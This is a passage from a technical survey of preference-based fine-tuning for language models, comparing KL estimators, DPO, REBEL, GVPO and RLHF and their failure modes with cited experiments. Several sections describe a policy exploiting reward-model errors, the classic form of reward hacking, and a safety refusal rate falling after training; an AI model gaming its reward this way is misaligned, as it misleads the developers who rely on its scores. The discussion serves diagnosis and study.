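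The penalty from $k_3$ is also a side effect of the correction term $e^{-u}-1$, which is there to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by any constant leaves the estimate unbiased but, as Tang and Munos point out, multiplies the strength of the penalty in the loss by the same constant.

#### The same estimators in the reward

In the reward, $k_1$ gives the correct gradient, since the term it leaves out is zero. $k_3$ does worse there than in the loss. Treating each response as a whole, its extra term $e^{-u}$ contributes $+\beta\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$ to the ascent direction. Training therefore maximises

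$$\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$$

When the policy is close to the reference model, the two divergences nearly cancel, so there is hardly any penalty. Further away, the last term gives the policy an unbounded reward for driving the probability of responses that the reference model produces towards zero.

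Shah and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, testing $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss. With $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every $\beta$ they tried. With $k_1$ in the loss, training was unstable in several settings and otherwise resembled training with no KL penalty.

The other two combinations were stable. At $\beta=0.05$, $k_1$ in the reward scored higher than $k_3$ in the loss, by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on university science questions for Qwen, and by 16% and 4% for Llama. Part of this gain may come from a weaker penalty, because the two penalties may not constrain the policy equally at the same $\beta$, and smaller values of $\beta$ gave higher scores.

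Tang and Munos found little difference between using the correct gradient and putting $k_3$ in the loss when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stayed close to its reference, where the two divergences are almost equal. When they distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into the smaller one, which began far from its target, the correct gradient reduced the KL, but $k_3$ barely did.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compares the estimators on models that generate text by gradually filling in many positions. With $k_1$ in the loss, the estimated KL became strongly negative and the gradients exploded, while $k_2$ remained smooth. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of $k_3$ with the gradient of $k_2$, so the logged penalty is accurate and the update is correct. It also notes that $k_2$'s gradient becomes biased on samples from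 an older version of the policy.

When the samples come from an older policy, the KL estimate can be corrected by multiplying it by $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ in the loss and differentiating through that ratio too. The derivative of the ratio supplies the term that is missing when only the estimate is differentiated. This gives the full gradient for $k_1$ or $k_3$, even with fresh samples, where the ratio equals 1. Shah and colleagues describe a per-token version, which is unbiased for the token-level KL but not for the KL between whole responses.

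The token-level shortcut also ignores how an early token affects all the later terms in the KL over responses, which is the expected sum of the KLs at each token. If the policy matches the reference model on the first token $u$ but departs from it afterwards, a token-level loss doesn't change the probability of $u$, while the full gradient makes $u$ less likely. Weighting each token's gradient by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end fixes this. In Tang and Munos's distillation test, whole-response gradients reduced the KL faster than the best token-level loss.

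### Regression on reward differences

At $\pi^*$, and nowhere else, $b_\theta$ is the same for every response. Training can aim for this directly. For two responses to one prompt, the squared difference in $b_\theta$ is

$$\Big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')-\beta\,h_\theta(y,y')\Big)^2$$

where $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio gap in DPO and IPO. $Z$ cancels as it does there. For the pair (D, A), the loss requires $\beta h_\theta=3$, the actual reward gap, whereas IPO has the same goal for every observed win. This is the loss in REBEL, which Gao and colleagues apply in rounds, measuring the log-ratios from the previous round's policy. It needs no value network and no clipping.

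Group variance policy optimisation (GVPO), the method in *GVPO++*, extends the loss to $K$ responses by minimising the variance of $b_\theta$ within each group:

$$\mathcal L=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(b_\theta(y_i)-\bar b\big)^2,\qquad \bar b=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}b_\theta(y_j)$$

Summing REBEL's loss over all pairs in the group gives the same loss up to a constant factor. The original paper, *GVPO* (2025), implements it by changing a few lines of a standard GRPO loss.

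#### Why the optimum needs no importance weights

The loss is never negative and is zero at $\pi^*$, whichever policy generated the responses. If the sampling policy $\mu$ can produce every response that the reference model can, the expected loss is zero only when $b_\theta$ equals some constant $c$ on all of them, so $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp((r-c)/\beta)$. The probabilities must add to one, so $c=\beta\log Z$ and $\pi_\theta=\pi^*$. As with DPO, $\mu$ affects only the weight given to each error.

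The distribution $\mu$ must have full support. If $\mu$ never produces A, a policy that answers A 90% of the time and divides the rest between B, C and D in the target's proportions has zero loss. Top-p sampling can exclude responses in this way. As with DPO, the choice of $\mu$ also matters if the network can't represent $\pi^*$.

#### Why the gradient matches the policy gradient

With the samples held fixed, the expected gradient of the loss, up to a factor that depends only on $K$, is

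$$-\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\big(b_\theta(y)-\mathbb E_\mu[b_\theta]\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

If $\mu=\pi_\theta$, the subtracted average is an ordinary baseline and the expression equals $-\beta\nabla_\theta J$. A descent step on the regression loss is then a policy-gradient step with a different learning rate. The correct gradient from $k_2$ is the special case with no reward and no centring.

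The baseline becomes necessary when the samples don't come from the policy. At $\pi^*$, $b_\theta$ is 1.548 for every response. Without a baseline, samples from the reference model therefore push the policy back towards that model, moving the log-probabilities of A to D by 0.49, 0.20, −0.18 and −0.51 on average. Tang and Cohen (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, warn that naively reusing the on-policy gradient on off-policy data does not reach the target. Their algorithm is based on the fact that $b_\theta$ is constant at the optimum.

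The policy gradient resembles DPO when it is written for pairs. For two samples from the policy, it multiplies the difference of their log-probability gradients by $\Delta r-\beta h_\theta$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap. DPO, averaged over many annotators, multiplies the same difference by $\sigma(\Delta r)-\sigma(\beta h_\theta)$. Both factors are zero at $\pi^*$ and are nearly proportional for small gaps, but the sigmoid reduces the influence of large ones. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) restores some of that influence by weighting each preference pair by its reward gap. This improved on both unweighted preferences and policy gradients in routing and packing problems.

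GVPO's developers compared methods on the Qwen 2.5 Math model and reported an average score of 52.0 for GVPO, 2.7 points above GSPO and 5.3 above GRPO. REBEL's developers reported that it outperformed PPO and DPO on summarisation, but in later tests by Yun and colleagues it was roughly level with RLHF. GVPO and REBEL normally measure the KL divergence from a recent policy, so the penalty for moving away from the original model weakens with each round.

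#### Fitting single responses

Regression on a single response needs $Z$. Without it, the loss would ask for a probability of $0.1\times e^3=2.0$ for D. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, avoid estimating $Z$ by changing the reward. They replace each response's reward with its quantile $q$, the share of reference responses that score no higher. For reference samples with continuous rewards, $q$ is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the original scale, so

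$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{q/\beta}\,dq=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

The loss is the squared difference between $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $q-\beta\log Z$. At $\beta=0.1$, the target makes the best response 10 times as likely as under the reference model and the median response about one-fifteenth as likely. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if rewards were normally distributed with variance 1, estimating $Z$ at that $\beta$ would take about $10^{40}$ samples.

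The drawback of using quantiles is that they change the target. A response's quantile is its win rate against the reference model under a judge who always picks the higher reward, so the size of a reward gap no longer matters. Estimating the quantiles also requires generating and scoring reference responses for every prompt before training, and results improved with more of these responses.

On LeetCode programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model passed 20.9% of test cases before training, 26.1% after REBEL, 30.2% after DPO and 32.7% after quantile regression. Fine-tuning only on correct solutions lowered the figure to 18.8%. In chat experiments, REBEL and quantile regression produced less length-biased policies than DPO, which uses only the label for which response was preferred.

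## When classification and reward maximisation give different models

Under the ideal conditions described earlier, DPO and KL-regularised reward maximisation both produce $\pi^*$. In practice, annotators compare few of the possible responses, most pairs have only one label, networks have limited capacity and reward models have errors. Each of these causes the two methods to produce different models, and DPO's is not always the worse one.

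### Responses that nobody compared

Suppose annotators only compare A with B, and prefer B 73.1% of the time. With unlimited labels, DPO fits this rate, which fixes $\pi(B)/\pi(A)$ at $0.75\times e=2.04$. The loss doesn't involve C or D, so every policy with this ratio has the minimum loss of 0.582. The last column of the table gives each policy's score $J$ on the KL-regularised objective.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | $J$ |
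|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target $\pi^*$ | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 | 1.548 |
| Gradient descent from the reference | 0.234 | 0.477 | 0.193 | 0.096 | 1.067 |
| Nearly always C | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.990 | 0 | 0.445 |
| Only A and B | 0.329 | 0.671 | 0 | 0 | 0.195 |

The second row assumes a separate parameter for each response. Training raises B's unnormalised log-probability by 0.5 and lowers A's by 0.5. The probabilities of C and D change only because all the probabilities must add to one. In a real network, shared parameters determine how the probabilities of C and D change.

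Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that a DPO model can have infinite KL from the reference model, and therefore a $J$ of minus infinity, even if its implicit reward has a small mean squared error $\varepsilon$ over reference samples. The model can give every response in the data only $\exp(-\sqrt\varepsilon/\beta)$ times its correct probability and put the missing probability on a response that the reference model never produces. With $\sqrt\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, 9.5% of the probability is missing. A real language model gives no text a probability of exactly zero, but if 10% of the probability goes to a text with reference probability $e^{-500}$, that text alone adds about 50 nats to the KL.

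RLHF avoids this outcome if the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$. The exponential tilt then can't multiply any response's probability by more than $e^{2R/\beta}$, so nonsense remains improbable at moderate $\beta$. With an unbounded reward model, RLHF could fail in the same way, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. The separation between RLHF and DPO therefore depends on bounding the rewards, which developers routinely do in RLHF by clipping or normalising them, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural bound.

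The positive results depend on the largest ratio of policy to reference probability. DPO's guarantee requires a cap on this ratio for every possible policy. In the toy example the cap is 10, because a policy could always answer D, which has probability 0.1 under the reference model. For text, the cap is enormous. RLHF's guarantee requires a cap only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most $2R/\beta$. That cap can still grow exponentially with the KL divergence, so RLHF's guarantee is better than DPO's but not tight.

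*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* points out that the negative result shows only that a bad policy can satisfy the accuracy condition. It is unclear whether DPO would return that policy.

In practice, the sign of this failure is a large KL on the policy's own samples, which can't be detected from the loss on the pairs. As a remedy, Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy, using the correct reverse-KL gradient. It needs no new labels or reward model. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO reduced the KL from 69 to 49 nats and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%, but it still did worse than PPO. A penalty can keep uncompared responses near their reference probabilities, but it adds no evidence that C and D are better than A and B.

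### One label per pair

If the data contain only one comparison, in which D beats A, the DPO loss keeps falling as A's probability approaches zero, as long as D keeps some positive probability. A policy that gives B 99.9%, D 0.1% and A nothing therefore has the same loss as one that always answers D.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, consider datasets in which each response appears in only one pair, and assume a separate parameter for each response. They prove that the minimisers of the DPO loss are then exactly the policies that give no probability to the dispreferred responses and some probability to the preferred ones. Such policies can put nearly all their probability on texts outside the dataset, and, as with the near-certain labels discussed earlier, changing $\beta$ doesn't rule them out. Hu and colleagues similarly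 conclude that, with one label per pair, the minimisers for the wider f-DPO family don't depend on the reference model. In practice, DPO models stay related to their reference models because of early stopping and shared parameters.

A developer can detect the problem early by checking whether the implicit reward gap on training pairs keeps growing. Fisch and colleagues recommend training a reward model first, then fitting the policy's log-ratio gaps to its reward gaps by squared error. This is REBEL's loss on a fixed set of pairs instead of fresh samples. Every gap now has a finite target, so A keeps some probability. But the coverage problem remains, because matching D's gap over A doesn't determine the probabilities of B and C. Their theorem that the method reaches $\pi^*$ therefore requires the pairs to cover all possible responses.

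*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a DPO-type loss improves the policy on weak prompts, it must make the policy worse on prompts where the reference model was already optimal. "Optimal" can mean that the policy's probabilities are in proportion to people's preferences. In the toy example, such a reference model would give D 0.644, and DPO at $\beta=1$ would raise this to 0.865. RLHF would do the same, since the exponential tilt multiplies the odds whatever their starting value. The theorem is therefore an objection to the target that both methods share.

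### Preferred responses that become less likely

DPO's loss depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses, and this gap can grow while both log-probabilities fall. If the preferred response's log-probability falls from −50 to −60 and the dispreferred one's from −52 to −80, the gap grows from 2 to 20 and the loss improves, even though the preferred response is now about 22,000 times less probable.

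This can't happen in a small step on one pair if each response has its own parameter, because such a step always raises the preferred response. It happens because responses share parameters. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues call it likelihood displacement and trace it to the vectors that represent tokens in the model's output layer. Suppose one coordinate of these vectors measures how affirmative a token is, with 2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its internal state along the difference between their vectors, which is +1. A step of size 1 in that direction changes the unnormalised log-probabilities by −2 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained most. (Training also changes the token vectors themselves, which partly offsets this.)

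Razin and colleagues saw this in real models. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agrees with a statement and had one-token answers. The table gives the average over ten prompts, before training and after the largest drop.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred token | Gains by tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
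| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None notable |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", so the drop was harmless. The serious cases were pairs of responses with similar meanings. The effect also appeared in a realistic setting, when Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

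For longer responses, they predict the effect with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred and dispreferred responses. The score is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2$$

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals more effectively than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss. However, it also discards comparisons between similar responses, which may carry the finest distinctions in the data.

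Fisch and colleagues analyse another case of shared parameters, a model that draws each word independently. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of three equally likely words and is trained to prefer "yes sir" to "no sir". Since "sir" appears in both responses, training raises only the score of "yes" and lowers only the score of "no". The probability of "yes sir" rises from 11% to a peak of 16%, then falls towards zero as the probability of "yes yes" approaches one. Stopping early would help here, but the best stopping point differs between pairs.

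A drop in the probability of the responses in the training data can also be a good sign. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose feature vectors are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a reward that is linear in the features. Annotators compare only the first two. With reward weights of 1 and 10, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. The model can infer from the comparisons that the third response is best. (The printed example has the weights in the opposite order, which would make the unseen response the worst.) Starting from equal probabilities, the optimal policy at $\beta=10$ gives the three responses probabilities of 0.20, 0.31 and 0.49, so both responses in the data lose probability to the better, unseen one. In simulations with 100 responses and 16 features, DPO and online reinforcement learning both behaved this way. When the responses had no features in common, DPO raised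 the probability of unseen responses regardless of their quality.

A falling log-probability is therefore a reason to read samples from the policy and see which responses have become more likely. The 2026 speech experiments by Vu and colleagues support the same caution.

### Networks that cannot represent the target

The failures so far involve too little data or the path that training takes. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* gives an example of failure with unlimited data, correct comparisons and an optimiser that finds the exact minimum. Three responses P, Q and S have rewards 2, 3 and 1 and start with equal probability. The policy has only one parameter, $\theta$, and gives them probabilities in the proportions $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can't raise the probability of P without lowering that of Q.

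| Training at $\beta=1$ | P | Q | S | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between P and S | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 2.17 |
| KL-regularised reward maximisation | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 2.42 |

In the second row, DPO correctly learns that P beats S, but raising the probability of P makes the best response rare, so the policy ends up worse than the reference model. Reward maximisation with the true reward can't end up worse on any network that includes the reference model, since keeping the reference model is always an option. The paper proves the reversal for large $\beta$, where a linear approximation holds, but the figures in the table are exact. Full coverage doesn't prevent the reversal, because how often annotators compare each pair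 determines which errors the policy makes.

The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable offset to each response's implicit reward. A penalty restricts the offsets to those that would not change the reward-maximising policy near the reference model. In the example, the offsets for P and Q must be equal. AuxDPO then gives Q a probability of 0.506 however uneven the counts are, as long as the data include all three pairs. The probability moves in the right direction but falls short of 0.664 because the equivalence with reward maximisation holds only for large $\beta$.

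The theory is less secure for real models. Each training response gets its own offset, and according to the paper, there should be far fewer responses than parameters. If the responses' gradients are linearly independent, only offsets of zero satisfy the restriction exactly, so the offsets can have an effect only if the penalty allows some deviation from it. Even so, after training on UltraFeedback with this method, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model correctly answered 39.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training.

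*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) works out which method performs best with unlimited data, as measured by the KL-regularised objective with the true reward.

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent $\pi^*$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both reach $\pi^*$ |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
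| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if the reward model and DPO's implicit reward can represent the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

In the second case, RLHF learns the exact reward and then finds the best policy the network allows, while DPO finds the best classifier of pairs. Collecting new pairs from the current policy doesn't always close this gap, but it can help in the last case, where online DPO sometimes beats both methods. In the third case, RLHF loses information by training a separate reward model, which DPO doesn't do.

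It is less clear which case is typical. Shi and colleagues argue that, for a network of a given size, the policy's task is harder than the reward model's, because a reward model only scores a finished response, while the policy's next-token probabilities have to encode the soft value of every possible continuation. But developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy, which counteracts this advantage. In their experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, RLHF outperformed online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, but did worse when they trained only the last part of the reward model.

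The direction of a KL divergence also matters when a model has limited capacity. Suppose half the answers in the target distribution are about 100 words long and half about 400, each group with a standard deviation of 20 words, and the model can produce only one bell-shaped range of lengths. The best fit by forward KL covers both groups, with a mean of 250 words and a standard deviation of 151, so many of its answers have lengths that the target almost never produces. The best fit by reverse KL covers only one group, with a divergence of only 0.69 nats.

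Hu and colleagues liken the difference between constrained DPO and constrained RLHF to this contrast. In a test with three responses, the two methods gave the same result without weight decay, and their results differed more as the decay got stronger. The analogy is inexact, though, because DPO on pairs minimises neither divergence over whole responses.

### Limited data

Even when both networks can represent their targets, one may learn its target from fewer comparisons. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the part of the reward that depends on the first token uses only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model trained with a penalty that favours using few features has squared error of at most about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ after $n$ comparisons. DPO's error is at least about $d/n$, because the soft value mixes in the reference model's behaviour and makes the policy's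 parameters depend on all $d$ features.

With $d=1{,}000$, $k=10$ and 2,000 comparisons, these expressions come to 0.19 and 0.50, ignoring constants. They cross at about 14,000 comparisons, beyond which the theorem no longer shows a difference between the methods. There is also no difference if the features describe whole responses instead of tokens. In a test on safety preferences with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an explicit reward model became more accurate than DPO's implicit one as the number of comparisons fell. This may partly explain why methods with a reward model did so much better in Yun and colleagues' summarisation tests.

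The practical check is to train a reward model on the same pairs and compare its accuracy on held-out pairs with the implicit reward's. If the reward model is clearly more accurate, fitting the policy to its scores can recover some of the difference without reinforcement learning.

### Errors in the reward model

Unlike DPO, on-policy reward maximisation searches for responses that the reward model overrates. For example, we can add a fifth response E to the toy example, with a reference probability of 0.0001, a true reward of 0 and a reward-model score of 10. At $\beta=1$ the optimal policy produces E 32% of the time, and the true average reward falls from 2.08 to 1.42. At $\beta=0.5$ it produces E 99.9% of the time, so the average reward-model score is almost 10 while the true average reward is almost zero.

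A thousand reference samples have only a 10% chance of including E, so its false score will probably never affect an offline method trained on them. A long on-policy run will eventually sample E, and each later update will make it more common. If the preference pairs don't include E, DPO gets no false signal about it, but its loss doesn't keep E's probability low either.

Clipping the scores at 3 would reduce E's share to less than 0.1% at either $\beta$, but it would also hide any real differences above 3 and would not correct errors within the normal range. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika and colleagues, 2024) shows why more data may not help. If the true reward lies outside the class that the reward model can represent, the bound on RLHF's loss of performance includes a constant that more comparisons do not remove. The corresponding term for DPO can be controlled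 through $\beta$. This result assumes linear rewards and log-linear policies, and it measures performance by reward without the KL penalty.

Shi and colleagues cite the film-review test in the original DPO paper as evidence that DPO does better when the reward model is weak. But DPO also beat PPO in that test when PPO had the true reward, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of reward-model error.

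Using several reward models gives some protection. Fisch and colleagues optimise for the worst case across a set of them. In their offline method, this amounts to fitting whichever model is closest and adding a forward-KL penalty. They tested this on summaries by varying how often the longer summary won in the training data. The judge was a separate reward model that tended to favour longer summaries. When the training data favoured shorter ones, five reward models with different length biases generally gave better results than any single model, and every method that fitted a reward model beat DPO and IPO. However, the researchers knew which bias to vary. A set of checkpoints from one reward model's training gave no improvement. On dialogue data without an added bias, the method did only slightly better than DPO, winning 49.7% of direct comparisons and losing 46.9%.

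### What to log during training

Any of these failures can occur while the training loss is falling. The quantities below take little compute to record, apart from generating the fresh samples that some of them need.

| Quantity | Warning sign | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of preferred responses | Falls while the pair loss improves | Probability is going to other responses, which may be better or much worse |
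| Log-probability of dispreferred responses | Keeps falling without levelling off | The policy is overfitting to pairs with one label |
| KL from the reference model, on the policy's own samples | Rises quickly while the pair loss looks normal | The policy is moving to responses that nobody compared |
| Effective sample size | Approaches 1 in each group | One response dominates each weighted update; a high value doesn't prove good coverage |
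| Entropy of the policy | Falls after the reward has levelled off | The policy is losing variety without getting better |
| Reward-model score and an independent judge's verdict | The score rises and the verdict doesn't | The policy is exploiting errors in the reward model |

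## Choosing an objective for the data at hand

A developer choosing an objective needs experiments that vary either the loss or the data while holding the other fixed. Few experiments separate the two completely, but together the existing experiments show which choices matter most.

### Fresh samples and negative weights

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods by whether they draw new responses from the current policy and whether they give some responses a negative weight. PPO does both. DPO uses negative weights on a fixed dataset, and fine-tuning on preferred responses alone does neither.

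One study trained language models on artificial rewards for response length. When the reward favoured the shortest possible answer, which the reference model almost never wrote, fresh samples and negative weights each helped, and DPO on fresh pairs did best. When the reward favoured the dataset's average length, all the methods did about equally well. A model that already produces good responses often needs only small changes, which plain likelihood training can make.

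On two general preference datasets, DPO also beat fine-tuning on the preferred responses, with models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses raised the probability of the dispreferred ones too, so the gap between the two probabilities hardly grew.

Reusing samples was less harmful than training on stale ones. In the short-answer test, PPO did about as well with eight updates per batch as with one. Fine-tuning on the best of several samples improved with two updates per batch but got worse with many, because it has no clipping to limit the effect of old samples.

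These models are small by current standards, and reward models scored the general preference tests. The theorem on negative weights proves only that they widen the gap faster on at least one dataset, so the case for using them depends on the experiments.

### Why a reward model helps when it adds no information

A reward model's only information about people's preferences comes from the preference pairs, and sampling from the policy adds no new human judgements. Processing data can't add information about its source (the data-processing inequality), so two-stage training should have no advantage over fitting the policy directly to the pairs. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that the two methods give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards and the optimisation is exact. They then investigate why two-stage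 training performs better in practice.

Their experiments on Reddit summaries compare offline and online DPO with almost everything else held fixed. The reward model and the offline DPO policy start from the same Pythia checkpoint and are trained on the same human preference pairs. For online training, the policy generates 25 summaries per prompt, and DPO trains on the pair that the reward model scores highest and lowest, with unchanged hyperparameters. Online DPO's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used only a fraction of the human pairs.

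Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations:

- If additional samples made optimisation easier, more of them should help. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate.
- If reward models benefit more than policies from varied data, the advantage should disappear when one model writes all the responses. A round of online training still improved the offline DPO policy.
- If offline DPO fails only because it regularises badly, the same regulariser should give the same result online. The gap remained.

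The one explanation the experiments could not rule out is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. Separate reward models classified held-out pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, and were also better at picking the best of many samples. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked samples almost as well as one the same size as the policy. On this account, the first stage finds a simple reward, and the second stage only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

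They also tested tasks where the advantage of online training should vanish. With two-word summaries, online training added only about 1 point. It added nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one.

The results of both tests have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so the preference pairs cover them better and offline DPO has fewer chances to go wrong. ROUGE-L compares each summary with a human-written one that the reward model doesn't see, so the reward model may have scored the summaries inaccurately.

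### When other models' responses work better

Fresh samples are not always better training data. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM Alignment?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO on either their own responses or other models' responses from UltraFeedback. The same preference model labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after one or two rounds.

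| Source of responses | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Other models | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Other models twice | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Other models, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then other models | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own twice | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama did best when trained on its own responses throughout. Zephyr, which started from a checkpoint with only supervised fine-tuning, did best when trained first on other models' responses and then on its own. The differences for Phi-2 are too small to support firm conclusions.

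Sun and colleagues attribute this to two stages of training, in which a weak model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer and later needs high-quality ones. To test this, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. At the start, the Llama 3 pairs raised the win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, the Llama 3 pairs added 8.6 points, while more UltraFeedback data added 3.0. Quality alone therefore doesn't explain the results, although this test used one model and the datasets may differ in other ways.

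The findings are compatible with those of Tajwar and colleagues. In their smaller general test, the reference model wrote the offline responses, so the pairs contained only responses within its normal range. UltraFeedback includes answers from much stronger models, which a weak policy would rarely write.

The paper also proposes a check to run before training. For each prompt, a preference model compares each of two responses from the policy with each of two from the dataset. If the policy's responses win more than half of all comparisons, the paper recommends training on them, and otherwise on the dataset. The printed formula for the score swaps the two sides, which contradicts the algorithm. The policy's responses won 62% of comparisons for Llama, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, which agrees with the better first-round choice in each case. Zephyr's share rose to 66% after training on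 UltraFeedback.

The check can fail. After Zephyr had trained on its own responses, its share was 58%, yet further training on UltraFeedback added 8.5 points, while further training on its own responses added 5.5. With SLiC as the loss instead of DPO, Llama's win rate fell from 28.9 to 12.7 in a second round of training on its own responses, despite a share of 66%.

### Changing the samples or changing the loss

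In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they updated the model that generated the training responses. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and scored mathematics responses with a checker and chat responses with a reward model. Even the offline version trained on the starting model's own responses, so it differed from the others mainly in how old the samples were.

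| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | not tested |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 |

Refreshing the samples helped much more than switching between DPO and GRPO. On mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing every step, which matters for systems that generate text in parallel with training. On chat, refreshing only every 100 steps made training too unstable. Chat responses also grew longer because the reward model scored longer ones higher, so the corrected AlpacaEval scores may still overstate the gains on chat.

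Two broader comparisons suggest that the exact loss matters less than the number of variants might lead one to expect. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms at equal compute on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, in more than 3,500 runs. The leading group contained IPO, DPO, GRPO, policy gradients with a baseline, and imitation of the best of several samples. The DPO runs collected new preferences during training, so they provide little evidence about offline DPO. The judge was right about 70% of the time and assessed responses to only 200 prompts, too few to rank the leaders.

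Li (2026) compared 20 DPO-style losses on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, using five random seeds each. No variant beat DPO significantly on GSM8K after a correction for multiple tests. The best variant led by 4.1 points, but a variant whose results vary as much between seeds as DPO's would need a lead of about 6 points to reach significance. The experiment therefore rules out large gains, but not smaller gains that would still be useful. Li also didn't tune the variants individually.

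In the same study, the ranking of methods changed with model size:

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Online reinforcement learning | 58.0 | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |

SimPO is a contrastive loss that divides log-probabilities by response length and uses no reference model. Its lead at 7 billion parameters comes mostly from formatting, because the scores count only answers in the required format. Under more lenient scoring, SimPO gets about 80.9 and supervised fine-tuning 80.3. On the harder MATH benchmark, the five methods tested at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.6 points of each other.

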